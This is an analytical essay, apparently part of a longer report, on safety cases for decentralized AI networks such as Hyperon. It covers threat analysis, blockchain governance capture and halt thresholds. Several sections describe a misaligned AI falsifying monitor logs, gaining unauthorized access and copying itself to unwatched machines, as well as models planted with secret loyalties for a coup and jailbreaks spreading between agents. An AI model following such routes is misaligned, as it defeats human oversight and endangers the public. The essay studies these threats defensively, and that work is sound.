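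The premise is therefore fairly strong for running a published model, or for reproducing an old one after a few years. It is unproven for training the first AI of a new level, which is what Goertzel needs. He expects Hyperon to do this because its preferred learning methods need less communication between distant machines, but it has not yet done so.

He also writes that in the world his architecture brings about, "the chokepoint is gone". If Hyperon would remove the chokepoint, its safety case can't treat the chokepoint's absence as an unavoidable fact. A fair assessment would count the loss of governments' power to pause AI against the project.

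Governments might also find a chokepoint other than the single training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its computing and disclose how much goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Such a system would cover the research that consumes most of Anthropic's compute, but it would be much harder to apply to a hundred independent operators.

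### When "safer" is enough

Suppose a closed laboratory has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and an equally capable network has a 2% chance. The network has half the annual risk, but it would still have an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, which few people would call safe enough. The test in OpenAI's framework is absolute, not comparative. The company does not deploy a model until the remaining risk is at an acceptable level.

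The network may also operate alongside the laboratory instead of replacing it. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is then 5.9%, compared with 4% for the laboratory alone, so adding the network raises the total risk even though it is the safer system. A comparison works better for self-driving cars, because on each trip the car replaces a human driver.

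A comparative claim is the right one when somebody will do the job anyway and the only decision is how. For example, a bank that has decided to use AI agents next year can reasonably ask whether a network or a laboratory would be the safer supplier. Goertzel believes that humanity is in this position, since somebody will build self-improving AI whatever any one government or company does. If he is right, it makes sense to choose the least dangerous builder. But if governments can still enforce a pause, they can choose to have neither system for now, so the network has to pass the absolute test.

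### A structural claim that engineers tested

Nuclear engineers have shown how strong the evidence for a structural property can be. The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small research reactor that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho. Its engineers believed it would reduce its own power if it overheated. As the core warmed, its materials would expand, more neutrons would escape, and the chain reaction would slow. The core also sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, which could carry heat away by natural circulation if the pumps stopped.

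On April 3, 1986, the engineers brought the reactor to full power, disabled the automatic shutdown, and switched off the main coolant pumps. The temperature rose sharply, but then the power fell and the reactor cooled without any action by the operators. Later that day they returned it to full power and stopped the flow that normally removed heat from the sodium pool. The power again fell by itself, and neither trial damaged the reactor.

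If the engineers had left the automatic shutdown on, a good result would have shown very little, because the shutdown system might have caused it. They also tested the real reactor at full power, against two of the most serious accidents for a reactor of this kind. They had calculated the temperatures beforehand and ran milder trials before the final ones, so a wrong prediction would have been obvious. The measurements closely matched the calculations. The trials did not show that the reactor was safe against sabotage or a sodium fire, or that a reactor with a different core would behave the same way.

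The operators of the example network could run a similar trial on a test copy. They would remove the models' safety training, switch off the monitoring, and give ten operators, including the five largest, a month to try to redirect the other ninety operators' machines toward a harmless target. Before the trial, they would write down how far they expected the ten to get. If the ten got control of the other machines, the claim about the property would be false, even if the models had behaved well with their safeguards on.

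The result would go out of date much sooner than the one from Idaho. Steel still expands when heated, as it did in 1986, but operators can sell their tokens, form alliances or move to the same cloud company, and attackers learn from failed attempts. The trial would have to be repeated after any such change, with attackers who are paid to succeed.

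## Finding the threats that the case must cover

The claim about ten hostile operators covers one kind of attack on the example network. A complete safety case needs a list of all the ways the network could cause a catastrophe. If the list leaves one out, good evidence about the others will not reveal the gap. Whoever writes the case therefore needs a procedure for finding threats in a system that has no single owner.

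### From the whole system to its parts and back

Clymer and colleagues propose six steps, adapted from an older engineering method that lists how each component of a machine can fail. The developer

1. describes the whole system, including its people and ordinary software, and the decision that reviewers have to make about it
2. turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers
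3. justifies any assumptions about the surroundings, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights without an AI's help
4. divides the system into subsystems, such as one agent and the program that monitors it
5. estimates the risk that a subsystem causes one of these outcomes alone
6. estimates the risk from subsystems acting together.

In the example network, three shared dependencies need their own entries as subsystems: the base model that 70 of the 100 operators use, the voting software, and the cloud company that three of the largest operators depend on. Dividing the network only into the obvious subsystems, which are the operators with their models, agents and monitors, would leave these out.

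The last step is the hardest because a thousand agents are hard to test together. Clymer and colleagues suggest starting with strategies that work better for a group than for a single agent. Many agents could attack at the same moment, before anyone has time to tighten the safeguards. Agents that run hospitals or power grids could threaten to stop working. A jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model ignore its safety training, could also spread from agent to agent. A network whose operators use different models is partly protected, because a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. But someone also has to isolate the jailbroken agents, and in a network it may be unclear who can.

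### Accidents in which every part works

Dividing a system into parts can also hide a threat. In the *STPA Handbook*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill because people could not drive their rental cars off. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the motion of the ferries triggered it. No part of any car had failed, and testing the device on land would have revealed no fault.

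Leveson's method for finding such problems is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analyst first lists the losses people want to avoid and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the controllers may be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents. The analyst then considers four ways each order could be unsafe, and finally works out what could cause each one.

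Suppose the operators of the example network discover that the base model that 70 of them use sometimes breaks into other companies' computers. They want to suspend it until someone repairs it. Suspension counts as a change, so it needs more than two-thirds of all the votes, and the total includes the votes of operators who don't take part. A time lock then delays the order by two days.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
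|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Operators with more than a third of the votes oppose it or fail to vote |
| Giving it causes harm | Hospitals that rely on the agents lose them without warning |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | News of the flaw reaches attackers while the time lock keeps the model running |
| It ends too soon | The suspension expires after a week, before anyone has repaired the model |

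The first row could happen without anyone opposing the suspension. For example, the cloud company might automatically lock a customer's account when the customer's machines seem to be attacking others. The flawed model triggers this lock on the accounts of the largest operator and the two others that rent from the same company. All three keep their voting software on the rented machines, so they cannot vote. The other 97 operators all vote for suspension, but they have only 65% of the votes, which is not enough. The model keeps running on their machines, even though the cloud company's lock and the voting rules both worked as designed.

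This scenario is easy to fix once an analyst has found it. The three operators could keep their voting software somewhere else. The network could instead count only the votes that operators cast, but then an attacker could win a vote by knocking opponents offline.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied the same method to a typical frontier laboratory, using public documents. One unsafe order it identified was a command to stop an agent issued after the agent had already done harm, because the decision took too long or the warning arrived late. A related method showed that laboratories' published documents named someone who could authorize early internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could later restrict that use. A network could easily repeat this mistake by writing detailed rules for admitting new models and none for removing them.

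The places where two controllers meet deserve particular attention. Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* describes a steelworks where a signal showing transport workers the state of a blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an onboard warning system and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the warning system and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

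The book also cites a suggestion that such problems get worse the more levels of management separate two groups from a common manager. The operators of the example network have no common manager, and they form 4,950 pairs. Nobody can study every pair, but an analyst can start with those whose agents exchange the most work and ask who would report a problem between the two operators.

Even a careful analyst will miss threats, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that different analysts would produce different lists. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. They took the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. A risk case would be even more useful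 for a network than for a laboratory, because each operator in a network knows mainly about its own machines.

### One misaligned system gains control

A misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might try to escape human control. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay named after Leveson's book, describes this as a breach followed by escalation rather than a single event. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI system can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. For example, it could falsify the logs its monitors read, influence regulators, or copy itself to machines that nobody watches.

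A takeover of this kind might have four stages:

1. Training gives a model a dangerous goal, and tests fail to reveal it.
2. The model gains access to machines or accounts it is not supposed to use.
3. It uses them to acquire more computing power, money and influence over its overseers.
4. People notice too late, or cannot stop it.

Decentralized operation doesn't affect the first stage, because what a model learns doesn't depend on how many operators later run it. It probably makes the second stage easier, because a hundred operators will differ in how well they protect their machines, and the model needs to find only one weak spot.

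Decentralization helps at the third stage. A model that took over the administrators' accounts at a laboratory might be able to alter every other model there and the records of what it had done, whereas taking over the largest operator in the example network would give it 15% of the votes and no direct access to anyone else's machines. But the model could still look for money and computers outside the network, where the voting rules don't apply. And if the dangerous goal came from the shared base model, the other operators using that model might have the same problem.

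The fourth stage depends on how people respond to a failed attempt. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one of them trying to cause a catastrophe. The risk is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one:

chance of catastrophe = chance that an attempt succeeds ÷ (chance that it succeeds + chance that someone catches it)

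Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the attempts continue until one succeeds or is caught, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The number of copies the developer runs doesn't change this, because the first discovery stops them all.

Now suppose that 70 operators run the same dangerous model, and that an operator who catches an attempt withdraws only its own copies. Each operator then has a separate 2% chance of a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one occurs is about 75%. If the first discovery made all 70 withdraw the model, the risk would fall back to 2%. The risk could be higher in both cases, because a model whose attempt fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some practice attempts during testing.

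Decentralization reduces the threat from a single system that goes wrong, as long as the operators' models differ enough. When many operators run the same dangerous model, decentralization can make the outcome much worse unless they have agreed in advance to respond together.

### A small group seizes power

A catastrophe could also come from AI that does exactly what its controllers want. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems could replace them.

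Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely. AI systems in the army or government might be openly loyal to one leader. They might be secretly loyal to someone. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

These threats can reinforce one another. In one scenario, the chief executive of an AI company replaces the research staff with AI systems that obey only the chief executive. The executive then orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Eventually an army buys weapons that run on these models, and the executive orders the models to seize power. The executive wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

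Decentralization most clearly blocks exclusive access. If many independent operators have equally good AI, they can check one another's models and help defend against a plot. Forethought gives similar reasons for avoiding a single national AI project. Outsiders might lack the expertise to find a secret loyalty in the project's models, there would be no rival systems to monitor those models, and every government department would depend on the same supplier.

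This is an argument for several independent AI projects, but a network with many operators may contain only one such project. In the example network, whoever trains the shared base model could reach 70 operators by planting a secret loyalty in it once. Decentralization would prevent this only if independent people could inspect the training. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the inside of the model. It also recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places, so that people can detect later changes. A network could do this well, because each operator could keep a copy. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty planted during training.

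Governments still decide whether to put AI in charge of weapons. Forethought advises them to buy military AI from several providers, so that one compromised provider cannot control enough of it to stage a coup. For this purpose, the 70 operators that share a base model count as one provider.

Open access could also help people who would otherwise have no route to power through AI, such as an army officer with no connection to an AI laboratory. Forethought would treat each capability differently. It would share help with strategy widely and give powerful hacking tools first to those who protect important systems. Several government bodies would oversee the development and use of military capabilities. An open network would need some way to make these distinctions, and its operators would have to enforce them.

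*All Watched Over* (2026), a July blog post by an AI safety researcher, makes a broader political argument for distributing power. It compares today's AI with the large, expensive computers of the 1960s. Personal computers later spread computing power more widely, but AI is currently moving toward larger models and data centers. The post argues that "no one entity should be in charge", including an AI with good values, and that builders must distribute power from the start because centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future. It attributes American democracy's survival to checks and balances, which do not require every president to be wise.

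This is a good reason to distrust a safety case that depends on one company's good intentions. But checks and balances work partly because courts, legislatures and presidents have different powers and known duties. A hundred operators who run the same software and earn money the same way might not restrain one another much. Centralization also has some safety advantages, as Forethought concedes. It could reduce the pressure to race and make it easier to protect model weights from foreign spies.

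### Attacks that nobody can undo

Whether wide access to AI is safe depends partly on the balance of offense and defense, meaning how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing or repairing it. With software, defenders can often use the same AI as attackers to find a flaw, and can send the fix to millions of computers in a day. An engineered pathogen is much harder to defend against. AI might help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate whole populations.

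Delay matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, they grow 64-fold in thirty days. A vaccine that arrives a month late cannot save anyone who has already died. Goertzel admits that this is a weak point in his argument.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats biological attacks as deliberate misuse with a fairly direct path to harm. A capable model is the hazard, the release of a pathogen is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. Dividing this path further is useful for a network.

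The attacker first needs access to a capable model. Decentralization makes this easier, because an operator who refuses a customer cannot stop the customer from asking someone else. Suppose each operator in the example network wrongly accepts one dangerous request in 100, and their mistakes are independent. A customer who tries all 100 operators then has a 63% chance that at least one accepts. A single laboratory with the same error rate would have a 1% chance of accepting the request, although the customer could try again under other names. The operators could share a list of customers they have refused, but they would need to agree on who belongs on it and find a way to make careless operators use it.

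The attacker must then obtain materials and make the pathogen. Decentralization leaves this stage mostly unchanged, because it happens in a laboratory rather than on the network's computers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can still refuse a suspicious order. Because the network's operators don't run such controls, the safety case may rely on them only if it provides evidence that they work.

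A network might help defenders after a release by giving hospitals and researchers in many countries access to good AI. But defenders benefit most if they get a new capability before attackers do, and Forethought recommends giving them hacking tools first for this reason. A laboratory can give vaccine researchers a new model six months before anyone else, but defenders get no such head start in a network that offers each new model to everyone on the same day.

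A network still has an advantage over freely downloadable models, because its operators can at least refuse requests and keep records. The rating for this threat therefore depends on what the network is compared with.

The acceptable probability should also be lower for a pandemic than for an attack that kills 50 people. Clymer and colleagues recommend a table like the one used in aviation, which pairs five levels of severity with five of likelihood and lowers the acceptable likelihood as severity rises. If a safety case set a single limit for all harms, its writer could meet that limit with evidence about small attacks that is barely relevant to a pandemic.

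### The threats in the full case

The marks below compare the example network with an equally capable closed laboratory. They show what a reviewer should assume before seeing further evidence. They give only the direction of each change, so adding them up would be misleading. A small increase in pandemic risk could outweigh a large reduction in another risk.

| Threat | Effect of decentralization | Reason |
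|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system gains control | Reduced | Taking over one operator gives a system at most 15% of the votes, though a shared dangerous model could cancel this benefit |
| A small group seizes power | Reduced | No small group has the best AI to itself, though whoever trains the shared model could plant a secret loyalty |
| Misuse that nobody can undo | Increased | A customer whom 99 operators refuse needs only one to accept |
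| Shared failures | Unchanged | Seventy operators use one base model, so a single flaw can still affect most of the network |
| Combined capability | Increased | Agents at different operators could contribute to an attack that no operator sees as a whole |
| Stolen copies | Increased | If each operator holds a full model, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security |
| Captured voting | Increased | Anyone can buy tokens, while a private company can choose its shareholders |
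| Runaway growth | Unchanged | Dividing ownership does not by itself slow improvements that all the operators share |

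## Showing who can inspect, change and stop the system

Dividing a network among many operators protects people from a small group or one misaligned system only if no small group controls the network in practice. The safety case therefore has to show how many parties could change the system, how many could stop it, and who would notice a problem.

### Capture and halt thresholds

The *capture threshold* is the smallest number of parties who together can change the system as they wish. The *halt threshold* is the smallest number who together can stop it.

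In the example network, a change requires two-thirds of the votes. The five largest operators have 55% and need 25 of the small ones to reach that share, so the capture threshold is 30 operators. Only three operators are needed to block a change, because the largest and any two of the next four together have 35%.

Three operators may also be able to stop the network's ledger. On most blockchains where votes are weighted by stake, a new entry counts only after *validators* (the operators who check entries) holding more than two-thirds of the stake approve it. If the example network works this way, operators with 35% of the stake can stop the ledger by switching off their machines.

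The two-thirds rule follows from a mathematical limit. When messages can arrive late, *n* computers can reliably agree only if fewer than *n*/3 of them are faulty or dishonest. Suppose 100 operators have one vote each and 33 of them are dishonest. An honest operator can't wait for more than 67 replies before it acts, because the other 33 may never answer. But any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, so at least one operator in both groups is honest and will refuse to approve two contradictory entries. If 34 operators were dishonest, an honest one could wait for only 66 replies. Two groups of 66 may share only 32 members, all of whom could be dishonest and approve both entries.

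The three operators with 35% of the votes exceed this limit, so they could also get contradictory entries approved if they were able to delay messages between two halves of the remaining operators, each with 32.5%. They would approve one entry with one half and a contradictory entry with the other, reaching 67.5% both times. One half might then have a record that the network had suspended a dangerous model, while the other had no such record.

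One cloud company hosts the largest operator and two of the next four. It has no votes, but it could stop the ledger by switching off their machines, so the ledger's true halt threshold is one party.

Researchers who study blockchains usually give a single figure, the *Nakamoto coefficient*, which is the number of parties sufficient to attack a system. *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022), a study by the security company Trail of Bits for DARPA, an American military research agency, gives the coefficient for several networks. For Bitcoin, it is the number of parties that together hold more than half of the computing power and could rewrite recent entries, so it resembles a capture threshold. For most blockchains that vote by stake, it is the number that together hold a third of the stake and could pause the network, which makes it a halt threshold. The example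 network would have a coefficient of three, which leaves out the fact that forcing a change takes 30 parties.

People can also change a system without a vote. Sultanik and colleagues point out that the people who maintain a blockchain's software can alter how it works, and even what past transactions mean. If all 100 operators install updates without reading them, anyone who can publish an update can take control of the network. The safety case should therefore state how many people can publish updates before it counts votes.

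### How concentrated control is in real networks

Several real networks have been more concentrated than the example. These are some of the figures Sultanik and colleagues collected in August 2021.

| Blockchain | Validators | Parties who together had a third of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 1,041 | 25 |
| Solana | 876 | 19 |
| Cosmos | 125 | 6 |
| Binance Smart Chain, now BNB Chain | 21 | 5 |
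| Fantom | 46 | 3 |
| Polygon | 100 | 2 |

Stakes have changed since then, so a safety case would need current figures. It would also need to show who owns each validator. On Binance Smart Chain, it took seven validators to reach a third of the stake, but the cryptocurrency exchange Binance controlled three of them, so those seven validators represented only five separate parties.

Bitcoin had about 59,000 computers on its network, by the same researchers' estimate. But the four largest mining pools, which combine many people's machines, had more than half of the network's computing power. An attacker needs less than half if messages travel slowly, because honest miners then waste effort on outdated entries. Sultanik and colleagues calculated that a few minutes' delay would reduce the share needed to 40%, and a delay of less than an hour could reduce it to 20%. Three internet providers carried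 60% of Bitcoin's traffic and could have caused such delays.

Bittensor is a closer comparison because it pays participants for AI work. It consists of subnets, which are separate markets for particular AI tasks. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analyzed nearly two years of daily records from 121,567 wallets. They work for FLock.io, a company with its own decentralized AI platform. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of it. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Rewards depended much more on stake than on the quality of the work, which helps large holders keep their share of the stake.

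One person can have many wallets, and one validator's wallet can hold tokens that many people have entrusted to it. The data end in February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values stake. By March 2026 the network had 128 subnets with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). That is twice as many subnets as Lui and Sun studied.

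The distribution of stake, however, hardly matters for changes to Bittensor's software. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation controlled all such changes in mid-2026, and the network had no voting on its ledger. Two of the three keys are enough, according to the project's roadmap, which calls this a "centralized model" that was useful at the start. The capture threshold is therefore two key holders. If Jacob Steeves deploys changes alone, as Covenant AI's founder alleges in Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre*, the threshold is one. Steeves denies having abused his position, The Block reports.

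The December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* also required a majority in a senate of leading validators to approve a change, but Bittensor has since removed the senate. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, up to 32 large validators and subnet owners would review whatever two of the three key holders had approved. A change would take effect automatically after one or two days unless at least 51% of the reviewers voted against it. With 32 reviewers, 17 would have to object in time, and anyone who didn't vote would in effect consent.

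### Fake operators and bought votes

Counting operators is useful only if each one is a different party. In a *Sybil attack*, one party pretends to be many. Sultanik and colleagues note that adding a computer to a blockchain network takes only one inexpensive cloud server. If the example network gave every operator one vote, an attacker who registered 201 fake operators alongside the 100 real ones would have more than two-thirds of the votes.

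AI agents make fake identities even easier to create. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but only about 90,700 were active during a three-week period.

Voting by stake removes the direct benefit of fake identities, since an operator with 10% of the tokens still has 10% after dividing them among fifty names. But the count of separate parties may still be wrong. If one investor secretly owned 25 of the small operators, that investor and the five largest operators could force a change, so the capture threshold would be six instead of 30. The claim that no ten operators can change what the others run would be false, and a reviewer could not discover this from the ledger.

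Limits on large holders have the same weakness. Lui and Sun tested a rule that ignores any stake above a cap, set so that 88% of wallets fell below it. In their data, the rule raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. In the example network, a cap of 1% of the tokens would raise the capture threshold from 30 to 65, and the number of operators needed to block a change from three to 30. But the five largest operators could regain all their votes by dividing their tokens among 55 wallets with 1% each.

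To prevent this, a network must make it more expensive for one party to run several operators than for several parties to run one each. Sultanik and colleagues cite research showing that a blockchain open to everyone cannot spread control well without such a cost. Nobody knows how to impose one without a trusted authority that checks identities. The example network could hire a firm to find out who owns each operator. But that firm would then decide who may join, so the safety case would have to count it as another party with control.

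An attacker can also acquire votes legitimately, by buying tokens. In *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, Molly White describes a September 2026 attack on a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode in June. Someone bought enough tokens to win a vote and take control of two applications that held $9.5 million. The tokens cost $20,200, about 0.2% of that amount.

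Weak governance has led to much larger losses. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) describes two thefts in April 2026, of about $285 million and $292 million, in which attackers exploited governance weaknesses rather than errors in code.

If token holders can vote to change an AI network, its safety case should compare the cost of buying control with what control is worth to an attacker. That value depends on what the network's agents can do, and it doesn't fall with the token price. If the price fell by 90%, buying enough votes to redirect the agents would cost roughly a tenth as much, but the agents would be just as dangerous. The safety case could name a token price below which the network stops accepting changes by vote.

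### How quickly networks have acted in emergencies

Several blockchain emergencies provide some evidence of how fast a network can act and who decides.

| Emergency | Response | Time from the start | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, March 2013: two versions of the software disagreed and the ledger split | Two large mining pools returned to the older version | About six hours | Developers and the pools' operators |
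| Ethereum, June 2016: a thief took about $50 million of tokens from The DAO, an investment fund | New software moved the tokens to a refund account | About a month | Developers wrote the software and most operators adopted it |
| BNB Chain, October 2022: an attacker created about $570 million of new tokens | Validators stopped the blockchain | A few hours | The project's team, which contacted 26 active validators |
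| Bittensor, July 2024: a thief emptied users' wallets | The foundation stopped all transactions | 35 minutes | The Opentensor Foundation |

Ethereum's developers could take a month to change the ledger because The DAO's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the tokens for several weeks. Some operators rejected the change and kept running the original ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Operators in an AI network who disagreed with an order to suspend a model could likewise keep running it.

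The fastest response came from a single organization. In The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the foundation says it noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes after the theft began and isolated the validators 15 minutes later. Four cases can't establish a rule, and rewriting a ledger is harder than stopping one. But Bittensor's speed depended on the same central control that gives it a low capture threshold.

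The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) describes an August 2026 case in which independent validators had too little time to install a security fix. Cosmos Labs, which maintains software that several blockchains use, released the fix for a serious flaw one evening. The first attack began about 20 hours later, and the attackers took $5.7 million from six blockchains. According to a statement in the article, 38 independent validators could not assess, build, test and coordinate the upgrade in that time. Cosmos Labs had also kept the release notes vague to avoid helping attackers, so the validators had less reason to hurry. An AI network that discovered a new jailbreak would face the same dilemma of how to convey urgency to its operators without helping attackers.

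Validators can agree to stop a blockchain before an attack, though. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) reports that they halted one of the main Cosmos blockchains around December 1, 2026, to fix a flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

A safety case should measure how long people take to decide to stop the system separately from how long the system then takes to stop. OpenAI's 35-second figure excludes the decision, which may take much longer than the stop itself in a decentralized network.

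### Making a stop fast but hard to abuse

A low halt threshold allows a quick stop but gives a few parties great power. If three operators can stop the example network in an emergency, they can also threaten to stop it unless the others pay them. If they carried out that threat, the safety measure would harm hospitals that use the network's agents.

One compromise is to give the emergency power to a small council. Suppose the operators elect seven guardians. Each has an 80% chance of answering an alarm within an hour and a 5% chance of being corrupt, and these chances are independent.

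| Guardians needed to stop the network | Chance that enough of them answer within an hour | Chance that enough of them are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99.99% | 30% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 85% | Less than 0.001% |
| 7 | 21% | Almost zero |

Requiring three guardians is a good choice on these numbers, because requiring five would make about one emergency stop in seven too late. But if all seven guardians worked for the same company, the figures in the last column would be far too optimistic.

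The guardians should also have no power except to stop the network. For example, ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, designed a security council that can cancel a proposal before it takes effect but can't make or alter one. After two years, anyone can revoke the council's power.

After the Neutron attack, the validators of Cosmos Hub paused their blockchain for about 24 hours. According to White, they used the time to move about 1.73 million tokens from the attacker's wallet to one that a group of validator companies controls. The same coordination could take tokens from someone who had done nothing wrong, so an emergency stop needs rules about what may change before the system restarts.

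In the example network, any three of the seven guardians might be able to pause the agents for 72 hours. A longer pause would need a majority of the operators' votes, and changing the software during the pause would still need more than two-thirds.

### What keeps running when the ledger stops

Stopping a blockchain works against theft because tokens are entries in its ledger, so nobody can move them while it is stopped. The Neutron attacker still kept $1.8 million by moving it to Ethereum before the validators acted.

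AI agents, unlike tokens, can keep working without a ledger. Goertzel plans to run most of Hyperon's reasoning off the blockchain, because strong encryption requires a lot of computation. Only a small layer that chooses the most valuable next steps would run on the chain. If validators stopped ASI:Chain, an agent would lose this guidance, but it could continue its ordinary reasoning on its operator's machines and finish any code it had already started.

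In the example network, three operators could therefore stop the ledger while agents kept running on the other 97 operators' machines. If each operator controls only its own agents, stopping every agent takes all 100 operators. The safety case should report a halt threshold of one for the ledger, because the cloud company alone can stop it, and a threshold of 100 for the agents.

A designer could connect the two by making every agent request permission from the ledger once a minute and stop if it received no answer. Three operators, or the cloud company, could then stop every agent within about a minute. But an operator could delete the check from its own copy of the software, so reviewers would still need proof of what each operator runs. They would also need regular, unannounced drills in which observers measure how long the last agent takes to stop.

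### Whether people could read the network's reasoning

These powers help only if someone notices the danger. Goertzel argues that people could inspect his network more easily than a laboratory's model. People have to infer a language model's goals largely from its behavior, whereas Hyperon does some of its reasoning with explicit symbols. Its logic engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks, reaches conclusions in steps that a person can read. For example, it might combine "this compound blocks enzyme A" with "people who lack enzyme A have seizures" and conclude, with a stated probability, that the compound causes seizures. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can check each premise.

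Being able to read a logic engine's steps would be an advantage, because those steps are the computation. Laboratories can also read the reasoning that their models write out, but that text may not match the computation behind the answer.

But only parts of Hyperon work this way, and Goertzel's plan to protect the network from theft would hide one of the most important parts.

| Part of the system | Who could read it | Main difficulty |
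|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge and logical rules | Anyone | The volume |
| Programs that the system evolves by trial and error | Anyone with access to the code | A program can work well and still be hard to understand |
| Ordinary reasoning off the blockchain | The operator whose machines do it | The operator can withhold or alter the records |
| Neural networks | Nobody, reliably | The same as for a laboratory's model |
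| The controller that chooses important next steps | Nobody | It exists only as encrypted pieces on many machines |

The controller matters because a logic engine has a vast number of possible steps at any moment, and Goertzel considers choosing among them the hardest part of making such a system work. A thief would want the policy that makes these choices, so Goertzel proposes splitting it among many machines. They would calculate each choice together without any one machine having access to the whole policy.

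An inspector might be able to see why a conclusion follows from its premises, but not why the system was investigating that question. For safety, the reason for the investigation can matter more than the logic. For example, a sound argument about how a virus spreads is useful both to someone designing a vaccine and to someone planning an attack.

Goertzel's design includes an audit layer that would record which machines took part in a choice and let auditors verify selected facts. These records could prove that the right group had authorized a step, but they would not reveal what the policy tends to pursue. An inspector would probably want a debugging log that contains the policy in readable form, but Goertzel warns that a single such log could destroy the protection.

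Even if every reasoning step were readable, there would be too many for people to check. Suppose the systems in the example network take ten steps a second for each operator, or 86.4 million steps a day in total. A person who spends ten seconds on each step can read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take 30,000 people. If one step in a million belonged to a dangerous plan, reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 steps a day would find one about every hundred days.

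Reviewers who know what to look for could search a graph of knowledge for every conclusion that depends on a suspicious premise, which is much harder to do in a neural network. To find dangers that nobody has anticipated, AI systems would have to do most of the reading, as they already do at the laboratories.

Goertzel also expects thousands of independent observers to examine an open network. Openness helped Sultanik and colleagues, who registered accounts with Bitcoin mining pools and read the available software. They found that three pools with about a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power did not properly check passwords, and one of them appeared to give every account the password "123". But publishing a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. In June 2021, 21% of Bitcoin's computers were running an old version of the main software that had a known vulnerability.

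To test whether the network's readable reasoning makes it safer, researchers could hide twenty harmful plans in a copy of the network and twenty in a comparable laboratory's system. Two equally skilled teams, one for each system, would have a week to find the plans, using only the access that outside inspectors would actually have. If the team examining the network found no more plans than the other team, the readable reasoning would not count as a safety advantage.

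### Who signs the safety case

Somebody has to sign the safety case and answer for it if it is wrong. The law also depends on there being a responsible party. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a frontier model.

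In the example network, the responsible party might be whoever trained the shared base model, the group that publishes the software, or the operators who sell the agents' work. Each could blame the others, because the trainer may have no control over how 70 operators use the model, and an operator may be unable to find out how the trainer made it.

A network's structure may not protect its members from liability. In November 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Lido DAO, an organization governed by token holders, on the theory that it was a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for all its debts, so an operator with 15% of the votes might have to pay for much more than 15% of the damage.

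Ruan, who works for the blockchain organization NetX Foundation, proposes turning AI agents into legally identifiable businesses. Separate bodies would set the rules for a task, carry it out and check the result. This separation is useful because operators who profit from the network should not be the only judges of its safety case. But an agent would be a poor signatory because, if the harm exceeded the deposit it could forfeit, the victims would still need a person or company to compensate them.

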